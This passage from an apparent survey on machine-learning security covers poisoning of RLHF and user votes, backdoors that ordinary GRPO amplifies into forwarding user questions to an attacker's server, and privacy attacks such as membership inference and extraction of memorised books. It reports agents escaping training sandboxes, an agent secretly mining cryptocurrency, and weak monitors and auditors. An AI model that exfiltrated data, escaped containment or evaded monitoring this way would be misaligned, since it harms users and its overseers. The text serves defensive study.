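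In RLHF, poisoned data must affect the reward model before it can affect the language model. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, measured both steps in an attack meant to make a model speak well or badly of a chosen target. The more reliably the poisoned reward model ranked the attacker's kind of answer above the one people had preferred, the more often the language model produced the answers the attacker wanted. This link grew stronger with each round of training. Below a certain level of poisoning in the reward model, every attack failed. Negative opinions were generally harder to plant than positive ones.

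Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied a much less powerful attacker, an ordinary user who can only send prompts and vote answers up or down. This user can't write the model's answers, but can choose a prompt that the model sometimes answers with a true statement and sometimes with a false one, and then vote for the false one. The attack depends on this variation. If the model always gave the same answer, the votes would have little effect, much as GRPO learns nothing from a group of equally good answers.

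They tested this on language models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the main experiment, the attacker supplied 10% of 2,000 training examples and tried to plant a false claim about an invented animal. The model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the question of interest to the prompts. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so routine testing would not have revealed the attack.

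False votes affected the model even when honest votes far outnumbered them. In an experiment with false financial news, the unmodified model picked the false headline 34% of the time, compared with 73% after training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with poisoned documents.

However, the attack is weaker than the multiple-choice results suggest. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the models mostly reverted to their original answers about the invented animal and the news. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of the answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was a more worrying exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after the ordinary 10% attack. The models could already write such code, so the votes only had to make it more likely.

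The attack's effect also depended on the training method. The figures above come from KTO, which learns from single up or down votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the effect on multiple-choice questions was only about 11%. Hillel and colleagues call the two results comparable, but the attack seems much weaker with DPO. Both methods learn from a stored file of votes, as offline reinforcement learning does, so the experiments don't show what happens when the model keeps producing new answers during training. If a company retrains its model on each new batch of votes, an attacker can see what the new version produces and vote again.

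### When clean training strengthens a backdoor

The attacks on feedback require someone to corrupt the reward. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that does not tamper with the reinforcement learning stage. The rewards are correct, the prompts are clean, and the attacker has no access to the training software.

Researchers poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B and of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In each poisoned example, the model used a tool to send the user's question to a server run by the attacker, then based its answer on the server's reply. After this training, the models contacted the server in only 0 to 0.2% of cases. At a rate of 0.1%, a safety test with 500 prompts has a 61% chance of missing this behavior.

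Lai and colleagues then ran ordinary GRPO. After training, the models contacted the server in 40% to 98% of cases on inputs like those in training, and in 13% to 30% of cases on questions from two collections not used in training. On Qwen3-8B, the rate stayed close to zero for the first 144 steps and then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300. On Haiku, it began to rise at around step 40 and reached about 98%. Three repeat runs on Haiku with different random seeds also jumped, but levelled off at 40% to 65%.

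This happened because contacting the server earned more reward. The server looked up the answers in public datasets and passed any question it couldn't find to a stronger language model, so it was right more often than the model in training. If one answer in a group of four uses the server and is the only one that is right, its advantage is 1.73. Even a very rare behaviour can start to become more frequent this way, because each success makes the next one more likely. The Qwen run sampled 64 answers at each step, four for each of 16 prompts, so a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of answers would appear about once every 16 steps.

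The timing fits this explanation. On Qwen3-8B, answers that used the server began to earn a higher average advantage at about step 80, well before the model started to use it often. The gap narrowed again once most answers in each group used the server, as the formula predicts. In another Qwen run, accuracy on training questions rose from 44% to 97% while the rate of contact with the server rose from 2% to 97%, so an engineer who monitored only accuracy would have thought the training was going very well.

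This case clearly shows the difference between learning from a fixed dataset and learning by acting. The poisoned examples alone left a backdoor too weak to notice, and it became strong only once the model began acting and receiving rewards. Supervised training can also produce a strong backdoor if the attacker supplies enough poisoned examples, but testers then have a chance to find it before reinforcement learning begins.

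The attack depends on several conditions. The training environment has to allow outbound connections, and the server has to stay reachable throughout. The fine-tuning data and the reinforcement data have to overlap, and the server has to hold the answers, which is why Lai and colleagues assume that the training questions are public. The model also has to start with enough poison. When they repeated the same 600 steps from a model with less poison, the backdoor did not grow. Their server could also look up the answer to every question in both training and testing, which a real attacker could rarely arrange. They think few attackers could both poison an earlier stage and keep a server within the model's reach.

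A second version of the attack is harder to detect, because the model contacts the server only when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. This version also needs far fewer poisoned examples. On new questions, Qwen's rate of contact rose from about 1% to about 30% with the trigger and stayed at zero without it. Haiku's rate reached about 73% with the trigger and stayed at around 7% without it.

The attacker can see every question that the model forwards. During training, these include the developer's own prompts, which an outsider could otherwise only try to identify through membership inference. After release, they include whatever users type.

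The attacker can also use the server to change the model's opinions. In one experiment on Qwen, the server returned the right answer and an instruction to copy a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer. Qwen copied the recommendation, and GRPO reinforced it along with the right answer. On 103 printer questions outside the training data, mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%. In a similar experiment, the share of Qwen's answers to new coding prompts that contained insecure code rose from 6% to 72%, counting only answers given without contacting the server. A model trained without the poisoned examples stayed at 2%. The effect was much smaller on a third model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, where insecure code rose by at most 10 percentage points.

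The brand experiment failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which identified the recommendation as an attempt to make it advertise a product and refused to copy it. But Haiku kept sending questions to the server, because nothing in that exchange resembled what it had learned to refuse.

### Acting on real systems during training

Unlike training on a fixed dataset, training with tools lets a language model affect real systems while it is still learning. In Lai and colleagues' setup, each answer could include one tool call, so 600 steps with 64 answers each allowed up to 38,400 tool calls. Restoring an earlier version of the model cannot take back a question already sent to an outside server.

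Training a language model by reinforcement learning can go wrong even without an attacker. Lai and colleagues cite an account in which ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning. Alerts from the cloud provider's firewall revealed this activity, which the training run's monitoring had not detected.

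OpenAI paused parts of its training twice in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the first pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident happened during evaluation, not training. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were taking internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards.

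OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, during which the company strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. One reason for the pause was early evidence that an upcoming model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI had already counted its largest reinforcement learning runs and its staff's use of its strongest models among its highest-risk work. Both can combine a very capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access, but reinforcement learning exposes those systems to a model whose behaviour is still changing.

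The second incident did happen in training. In September, an agent learning a search task with a stored copy of the web, instead of the live internet, found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot service, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI attributed the incident to its network controls. It stopped the run and then paused all other training that involved tools for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed after 11 days. By then OpenAI had published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

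### Which defences help?

An isolated training environment would prevent the attack by Lai and colleagues. If the model can't reach the server, forwarding a question earns no extra reward, so GRPO would not reinforce forwarding. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now train on a stored copy of the web. The September incident shows that a single gap can defeat this kind of isolation, so the company has added a way to stop a run quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

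Isolation is expensive, and OpenAI says its new controls have caused great cost and delay. Isolation also doesn't help against a planted behaviour that earns reward without network access. Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to amplify any planted behaviour that earns more reward than the alternatives. A behaviour that exploits a mistake in the checking program would earn that extra reward even in a perfectly sealed environment.

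Reviewing the model's tool use could catch what isolation misses, but the results so far are poor. Lai and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a program that screens for harmful content, on 409 answers from a Haiku training run. It flagged 13, none of which involved the attacker's server. They then used a language model as an auditor and refined its instructions several times. Only one of the 22 answers it flagged was a real case, a precision of 4.5%. The auditor may also have missed real cases, which precision does not measure.

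Low precision is hard to avoid while the behaviour is rare, which is also when a warning would be most useful. Suppose an auditor catches every real case and wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary answers. If one answer in a thousand contacts the server, about 91% of the auditor's alarms will be false. Lai and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who looked specifically for unusual tool calls would probably find these cases. This is plausible but untested, and their auditor's final instructions already included flagging unauthorised requests to outside servers.

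An ordinary program may do part of this job better, because the training software has to carry out every tool call and can therefore record each address the model contacts and block any that the task doesn't need. A firewall exposed ROME. But a list of addresses can't show whether a call to a permitted service is harmful. OpenAI's monitoring goes further, combining detectors that inspect the model's internal activity with automated investigators that examine its actions and reasoning. The company estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it monitors. It aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, which is slow if the harm is a leaked question.

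Developers also need to test the model after the reinforcement stage, because a clean result beforehand is weak evidence of what rewards will strengthen. These tests should give the model the tools it had in training. Repeating them with the tools switched off would help show how much of an improvement comes from the model itself. In the run where accuracy rose from 44% to 97%, most of the gain would probably have disappeared without the tools. Tests that use random prompts would still tend to miss the version with a trigger.

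The advantage of safety training before the reinforcement stage is that it applies wherever the model is used. It protected Haiku from the planted advertisement, but only because the text was recognisably an advertisement. Lai and colleagues warn that a subtler bias might get through.

Poisoned votes need different defences because they arrive through a channel the developer opened on purpose. Hillel and colleagues recommend auditing user feedback but do not test a defence. Because the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their proportion, limiting the votes per account should help more than collecting extra votes from honest users. An attacker could respond by opening more accounts.

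## What private information leaks from each kind of system?

An attacker who only wants information can leave the system working normally, so the theft may be harder to notice than poisoning or deception, which make the system behave badly. A deep network can reveal that a record was in its training data, or reproduce the record. Federated learning puts the same information at risk, and more parties receive something computed from it. A reinforcement learner can also reveal the environment it trained in and the goals its owner gave it.

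### Membership inference in deep learning

A simple threshold on a model's loss does not separate records the model was trained on from records that are easy to predict. In 2017, Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced a more careful method. The attacker gathers similar data and uses it to train shadow models that imitate the target. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can train a classifier to tell a model's outputs on training records from its outputs on other records. The attacker then applies this classifier to the target's outputs, without needing access to the target's weights.

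Newer attacks also calibrate for how difficult each record is. Suppose a model's loss is 0.1 on a typical patient's record and 0.9 on a very unusual one. A threshold of 0.5 would label only the typical patient a member of the training data. But if models that never saw either record have losses of 0.12 and 3.0 on them, the typical patient's low loss is almost no evidence of membership, while the unusual patient was probably in the training data. Calibration therefore makes the attack more dangerous for people with rare conditions, who may also have the most reason to keep their records private.

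This comparison takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to train the other models. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading attacks train hundreds of shadow models. The paper's own attack trains a small number of models to imitate the target closely. It performed substantially better than earlier attacks and used less than 5% of the computation that the leading ones require.

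### When a language model repeats its training text

A language model can reveal the contents of a training record as well as its presence in the training data. Researchers call it memorisation when the weights encode a particular training sequence, and extraction when someone gets the model to reproduce it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a known 100-token training sequence and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50.

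A match does not always mean that the model memorised the text, because a good model can also predict text it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence. The method made Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which the model may have memorised, but also a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

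Their solution is to run the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. If $N$ unseen passages serve as controls, and a higher score means that the model produces a passage more readily, the evidence for a suspect passage $s$ is

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{controls that score at least as high as } s\}}{N+1}.$$

With 99 controls, a passage that outscores all of them gets $\hat{p} = 0.01$. An unseen passage would score this well at most 1% of the time. A high $\hat{p}$ does not show that the passage was absent from training, since the model may have memorised it without this prompt revealing it. The 1% limit depends on how well the controls match the suspect passages. If the suspect passages come from old encyclopedia entries and the controls from new ones, a change in writing style could distort the comparison.

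Reproducing a short passage is poor evidence that a model memorised it. On Wikipedia text, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 10-token endings from unseen entries about 24% as often as endings from its training data. Counting every match as memorisation would therefore considerably overstate how much the model memorised.

Longer passages, by contrast, can be memorised yet practically impossible to extract. For books and Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token passage could count as memorised even if the model's probability of producing it was only slightly above a threshold between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. The lower figure corresponds to a probability of about 29% for each correct token, because $0.29^{50} \approx 10^{-27}$. That is far higher than the model would give most unseen prose, but nobody could sample the model $10^{27}$ times to obtain the passage. The weights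 may therefore hold much more training text than a user could ever extract. Cooper and colleagues reserve the term "extractable" for memorised passages that the model will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of attempts.

Some text meets even that standard in commercial products. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in August and September 2025 and counted only long, nearly exact passages. For the first Harry Potter book, it reports recovering 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, while the other two at first refused. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies.

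Most attempts on eleven books in copyright recovered 10% or less of the text. The books tested were mainly ones that an open model was known to have memorised, and famous novels exist in many copies online. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a private letter that appears once in the training data could be extracted. They do show that a company's refusals and filters can fail to block memorised text.

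### Reading data from federated updates

In the simplest case, a federated server can work out a client's data exactly from its update. Take one unit in a network's first layer, with weights $w$, a bias $b$ and output $z = w \cdot x + b$. By the chain rule, the gradients of the loss for a single example are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}.$$

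The weight gradient is the input multiplied by a number, and the bias gradient is that same number. Dividing one by the other returns $x$, as long as the bias gradient is not zero. If a hospital reports a weight gradient of $(0.6, -0.2)$ and a bias gradient of $0.2$, the input was

$$\frac{(0.6,\,-0.2)}{0.2} = (3,\,-1).$$

If the inputs are standardised glucose and potassium readings, the server has now recovered the patient's glucose as three standard deviations above average and their potassium as one below. It did so without guessing or training its own model.

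Averaging gradients over several patients interferes with this calculation. Suppose a second patient has the input $(1, 5)$ and a bias gradient of $0.6$. The two patients' weight gradients add up to $(1.2, 2.8)$ and their bias gradients to $0.8$, so division gives $(1.5, 3.5)$, which matches neither patient's input. But many networks use units that output zero for some inputs. If only one patient in the batch activates a unit, the others contribute nothing to its gradients, and division again recovers that patient's input exactly.

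When there is no such shortcut, an attacker can use gradient inversion, which treats the problem as a search. The server knows the weights $w$ that it sent out and the gradient $g$ that came back. It starts from an invented input $x'$ and label $y'$, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them to make the two gradients agree:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \left\| \nabla_w\, \ell(x', y'; w) - g \right\|^2.$$

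The attacker holds the model's weights fixed and adjusts the data, the reverse of ordinary training. They can also add a penalty for unrealistic inputs, such as photographs that look like noise. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues survey several attacks of this kind.

A larger batch makes the search harder because very different batches can produce similar gradients, and the search can get stuck on the wrong batch. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so a batch of 100 has 307,200 unknowns, all mixed into one average gradient. The number of unknowns does not prove the data are safe, because a modern network's gradient contains millions of numbers.

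Taking multiple local training steps also helps hide the data. If a client takes a single step, the server can divide the change in weights by the learning rate to get the gradient. In federated averaging, the earlier client with 600 examples takes 300 steps before it reports. Each step after the first starts from weights the server has never seen, so an attacker has to simulate the whole sequence, including the order of the batches. Any privacy this provides is a side effect and isn't guaranteed. A client with ten records gets less protection because all its steps use the same ten records.

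In federated learning, clients do not normally see each other's updates, but they can sometimes work them out. If two hospitals with equal amounts of data train together, each can double the new average, subtract its own weights and obtain the other's. With ten hospitals, the same method gives only the average of the other nine hospitals' weights. Secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to hide individual updates from the server, does not prevent this subtraction.

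Every client can also run membership inference on each version of the shared model. If the model's loss on a patient's record falls suddenly after a hospital takes part in training, that suggests the hospital treated the patient. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that attackers can exploit differences between clients' data. If only one hospital in the group treats a certain disease, a match on a record of that disease can identify the hospital as well as the patient.

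### Whose trajectory was it?

Membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular data point, can apply to reinforcement learning. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) argued that the test makes sense when engineers collect the data beforehand, but not when an agent collects its own during training. Offline reinforcement learning, however, uses data collected beforehand. The argument is also doubtful for agents that learn online, since the steps they take may be doses given to real patients.

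Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked an offline learner on three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant). The attacker sees only trajectories produced by the trained policy and tries to determine whether another trajectory was in its training data. As in attacks on classifiers, the attacker trains shadow policies on known data. They then pair each shadow policy's output with a trajectory that starts from the same state, taken either from that policy's training data or from outside it. A second network learns to distinguish the two kinds of pair from the actions alone.

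The attack relies on temporal correlation, meaning that each step of a trajectory depends on the steps before it. A running robot's actions have a rhythm, and a policy that learned from a trajectory can pick up some of its rhythm. The policy can show this rhythm even though the training software splits trajectories into single steps and shuffles them, because the finished policy produces its actions in sequence when it runs. When Gomrokchi and colleagues trained the attacking network on shuffled trajectories instead of intact ones, its accuracy fell significantly.

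The attack's best accuracy for single trajectories was 84% on Hopper, 81% on HalfCheetah and 79% on Ant. For collections of 50 trajectories, it was 97%, 96% and 98%. Some of these figures are slightly lower than those in the paper's abstract, which gives accuracies above 84% for single trajectories and 97% for collections on all three robots. The attack was more accurate with longer episodes. On HalfCheetah, its accuracy for single trajectories rose from 55% with at most 10 steps to 81% with 200. Longer episodes give the attacker more evidence but also produce a better policy, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

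The figures for collections may matter more for privacy, since a patient or a regular chatbot user contributes many episodes. But the method for collections did worse than the attack on a single trajectory when it had five or fewer trajectories on Hopper, or fewer than 25 on HalfCheetah.

Other choices in the experiment favoured the attacker, who could draw on the same source of data as the victim and run the same training algorithm. That algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning, keeps the policy close to the actions recorded in the training data, which probably makes the training trajectories easier to recognise. If the trajectories outside the training set also came from a different exploration policy, the network may partly have learned to recognise that policy's behaviour, in which case the attack would identify the source of the data more than the individual trajectory.

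It is also unclear what counts as a member when a record has many steps. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robots that follow spoken or written instructions using camera images. It counts a trajectory as a member if at least a fraction $\rho$ of its steps were in the training data. If 150 of a trajectory's 200 steps were used, it is a member at $\rho = 0.7$ but not at $\rho = 0.8$. Two researchers testing the same attack on the same robot could therefore disagree about which trajectories are members if they chose different values of $\rho$.

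### Recovering the environment

An agent can reveal the place where it trained even if no individual trajectory is secret. When Pan and colleagues removed the obstacles from a grid, an agent trained to walk round them kept to the same route because it had memorised the map instead of learning to navigate.

They then tried to reconstruct 20 small floor plans from the policies of robots trained in them. The attacker could query the policy in any state and knew the goal, the rewards and some rules of architecture, such as that walls are one cell thick. They used a genetic algorithm, which generated many possible maps, found the best policy for each, and compared it with the robot's. It kept the maps whose policies matched best, combined and slightly altered them to make new ones, and repeated the process.

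The program recovered 95.83% of the map's cells when the policy gave a probability for each action, and 89.55% when it gave only its preferred action. Random search already recovered 69% and 61%, because most maps that obey the rules have a lot in common. On a 7 × 7 map, the attack using probabilities still reduced the errors from about 15 cells to about 2, which was enough to make out the rooms. A real building is much larger, and the attacker may not know the goal.

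In a second experiment, the attacker had to pick the agent's training environment from a list of candidates, which differed in features such as robot weight or road friction. Pan and colleagues trained shadow policies in each candidate environment, recorded how well every policy did in all of them, and trained a classifier to recognise the patterns. The classifier chose correctly 81% to 94% of the time from lists of five to nine environments. They note that road friction can reveal the weather during training.

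An agent that works equally well in many environments carries less information about any one of them. Pan and colleagues therefore suggest that training for robustness might also improve privacy, but they did not test this. Such training would not protect private information that an agent needs to do its job, such as the locations of doors for a delivery robot.

### Recovering the reward

A reinforcement learning agent's behaviour can leak its reward function, because a good policy is one that earns high reward. An observer can use inverse reinforcement learning to find reward functions that would make the behaviour optimal, but more than one always fits. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. The observer therefore needs another rule for choosing among them.

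In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (2021), Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues used this method to test whether differential privacy hides rewards. Their attacker knows the policy and how the environment behaves, and looks for a small reward function that makes the policy better than the alternatives by a large margin. They trained agents with eight private algorithms on 24 grid worlds, at nine privacy settings from $\varepsilon = 0.1$ (very strict) to no privacy. Then they measured the distance between the true and reconstructed rewards.

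The error did not depend on $\varepsilon$. Prakash and colleagues conclude that making the policy private does not make the reward private, and Lei and colleagues repeat this in their survey. One reason could be that the guarantee only limits how well an observer can tell apart two reward functions that differ slightly, so an observer may still learn roughly where the goal is.

The flat result also has a less alarming explanation. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one of the algorithms added noise with a standard deviation of about 2,080 to every update, although neighbouring reward functions differed by at most 1. A policy learned through that much noise should be close to random and contain little information. If the reconstruction from it was no worse than from an ordinary policy, the attack may have recovered little in either case, or the distance measure may not have captured what it did recover.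 Some pictures of the reconstructed rewards show an obstacle or a rewarding area clearly, while others mark dead ends as rewarding. The experiment is good evidence that a small $\varepsilon$ doesn't by itself show that a reward is hidden, but weaker evidence that observers can reliably reconstruct rewards.

### Prompts used to train language models

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the training questions can be valuable. Companies write or buy difficult prompts with answers that a program can check, and they may want to know whether somebody else has trained on them. The usual membership tests look for a fixed text to which the model assigns an unusually high probability. RLVR provides no such text, because the model generates its own answers during training.

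In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for a change in behaviour instead. They give the same prompt to the model before and after RLVR and collect eight answers from each version. They measure how much more often the newer version is right and how much its word probabilities have changed. A classifier combines these measurements into a score.

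Liu and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen training prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. On two Qwen models trained on mathematics with two RLVR algorithms, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.84. Older tests reached at most 0.65, even when the team adapted them to the model's own answers.

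An attack can perform well on average even if it identifies few prompts with confidence. When Liu and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the method detected 7% to 15% of the training prompts. The test sets had about 500 prompts each, so a single false alarm would exceed that rate. The figures therefore show how many training prompts scored higher than every prompt not used in training, so one or two unusual prompts can change them greatly.

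The main version of the test needs a lot of access: the trained model's word probabilities, a copy of the model from before RLVR, a program that checks answers, and similar prompts already labelled as used or unused. Results were mixed when the auditor had only the model's text. A classifier trained on one model size worked reasonably well on the other, but less well across algorithms.

The test fails on prompts that the model could already solve. Its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55 on these prompts, compared with 0.77 to 0.94 on prompts where the model's success changed. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all correct, so such a prompt leaves almost no trace in the model. The test can also wrongly identify an easy prompt as part of the training set, because the model may have improved on it by learning from similar prompts.

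On-policy distillation, a related method, also leaks its training records. A student model generates an answer, and a stronger teacher model provides word-by-word feedback on which continuations would have been more likely. The teacher may have access to a confidential reference answer, such as a doctor's notes on a case, that the student does not. The student learns from its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, but the method has no reward function, so it is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

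Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, asked whether the student reveals which records the teacher used. Their attacker already has the record, including the reference answer, and wants to know whether it was part of the training. The attacker trains eight reference models without the record, has the student write new answers, and computes for each word

$$d = \log p_{\text{student}} - \max_k \log p_{\text{reference } k}.$$

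If the student gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the highest probability from any reference model is 0.4, then $d = \log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. A positive $d$ means that the student assigns the word a higher probability than any of the reference models, which never saw the record. In one experiment, only 7% of words had a positive $d$, so averaging over all words would have obscured the signal. The attack gives positive values full weight and negative values very little.

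Across 15 students trained on mathematics, medicine or programming, the new attack had a mean AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing attack on each student. When Lu and colleagues let the older attacks use the same newly written answers, the best of them rose to 0.826, so most of the improvement came from examining the student's new answers instead of its loss on the reference answer. A version of the attack that uses only text still reached 0.66 to 0.85, so hiding the word probabilities is not enough to prevent the leak. Differentially private training reduced the attack to about chance, but also removed most of what the students had gained from the teacher.

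### The "No" in the table, and why the scores have no order

These results contradict the table in which Lei and colleagues mark "No" for membership inference in reinforcement learning. Gomrokchi and colleagues had already shown such an attack in 2021, the year before the survey first appeared. Lei and colleagues did allow that the attack might be adapted to groups of cooperating agents, but the 2021 attack worked on a single agent. Offline learners train on a fixed dataset, as classifiers do, but the leak also occurs without one. The RLVR models wrote their own answers during training, and the prompts still left a trace.

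We cannot say which kind of system leaks most, because the published scores measure different things, even among learners that act or that train on their own outputs.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Result | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trajectories (Gomrokchi and colleagues) | The policy's trajectories, its data source and its training algorithm | 79–84% accuracy at best | 50%, if half are members |
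| Floor plans (Pan and colleagues) | Queries to the policy, the rewards and the goal | 90–96% of cells | 61–69% by random search |
| Choice of environment (Pan and colleagues) | The policy and a list of 5 to 9 candidates | 81–94% accuracy | 11–20% |
| RLVR prompts (Liu and colleagues) | Word probabilities, the earlier model, an answer checker and labelled prompts | AUC 0.71–0.84 | AUC 0.5 |
| Distillation records (Lu and colleagues) | Word probabilities, the full record and eight reference models | AUC 0.83–0.97 | AUC 0.5 |

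The 96% for floor plans is the highest percentage in the table, but its baseline is much higher than the one for the choice of environment. An AUC of 0.84 also differs from an accuracy of 84%, because AUC measures how well an attack ranks the candidates, while accuracy depends on the attacker's threshold and on how many candidates are members.

Experiments on membership inference rarely use a realistic proportion of members among the candidates. If an attack correctly labels 84% of members and 84% of non-members, 84% of its "member" labels are correct when half the candidates are members. When only one in a hundred is a member, as may happen when somebody searches for a patient across many hospitals, about 5% of those labels are correct.

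The same test can also perform very differently on two systems that look alike. When Lu and colleagues applied Liu and colleagues' test to their distilled students, its AUC fell to between 0.47 and 0.62. Anyone using only that test would have concluded that distillation leaks very little. A low score can mean that a system is private or that no one has yet found a test that detects the leak.

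## Can privacy guarantees cover a learner that acts?

Differential privacy limits every attack, including those nobody has invented yet, which a test for leaks cannot do. Engineers know how to provide it for a network that learns from a fixed dataset, though the network loses some accuracy. Providing it is harder for a learner that treats patients or advises customers while it learns, because each action is also an output that could reveal private information.

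### Privacy for a fixed dataset

In ordinary gradient descent, nothing limits how far one unusual record can move the weights. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) set such a limit with an algorithm called differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the program picks a random batch $B$, including each of the $n$ records with probability $q$. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record in the batch and clips it, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise $z$, and divides by the expected batch size:

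$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{qn}\left(\sum_{i \in B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I).$$

The algorithm then updates the weights with this noisy gradient. An "accountant" procedure adds up the privacy loss from every step to give $\varepsilon$ for the whole run.

With $C = 1$, a gradient of $(3, 4)$ has length 5 and shrinks to $(0.6, 0.8)$, while $(0.3, 0.4)$ stays the same. Clipping therefore most affects the most unusual records, which calibrated membership attacks also detect best. The program has to clip before it adds the gradients, because one huge gradient could otherwise dominate the sum. The value of $C$ doesn't affect $\varepsilon$, because the noise is scaled in proportion to $C$.

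The program adds noise once per batch rather than once per record, so the noise has less effect when the batch is large. Google used large batches to train *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with 1 billion parameters. Training took 100,000 steps with an average batch of about 518,000 text sequences, and the guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ with $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. Google's researchers gave the model the beginnings of about a million training passages and found none that it continued from memory, even approximately. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount.

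Private training reduced VaultGemma's accuracy. The model scored 11.2% on the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with 39.8% for the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size and 6.0% for GPT-2, a model from 2019. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found a larger share of inaccurate facts in VaultGemma's output than in that of any non-private Gemma model it tested. This is probably hard to avoid, because the clipping and noise that suppress private details also suppress facts that appear in only a few sequences.

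VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training software could split a long document over several sequences, and it could sample the same document up to seven times. If a person's data appears in $k$ sequences, the guarantee for that person weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$ (and $\delta$ also grows), a rule known as group privacy. For a letter that appears in seven sequences, $\varepsilon$ rises from 2 to 14, which guarantees almost no privacy.

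### Protecting a whole client

In federated learning, the natural unit to protect is all the data on one person's device. The server can protect this data by clipping each client's whole update, however many examples went into it, and then adding noise. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes this method for Google's phone keyboard. The guarantee compares the trained model with one trained without any of a given user's typing.

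DP-SGD's privacy accounting relies on random batches, but a server can't choose phones at random when they are available only while charging and on Wi-Fi. Gboard therefore uses a relative of DP-SGD called DP-FTRL, which limits how often each phone can take part and adds noise to running totals of the updates. A widely used version arranges the totals in a tree, so that after 1,024 rounds a running total contains at most 11 noise terms instead of 1,024.

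Google states its guarantees in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a related measure with a strength $\rho$. A standard formula converts it:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The first Gboard model with a formal privacy guarantee, for Spanish in February 2022, had $\rho = 0.81$, which gives $\varepsilon \approx 9.4$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) reported more than twenty models with $\rho$ between 0.2 and 2, or $\varepsilon$ between about 4.5 and 15.6. According to *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025), every Gboard language model trained on user data had such a guarantee by July 2025.

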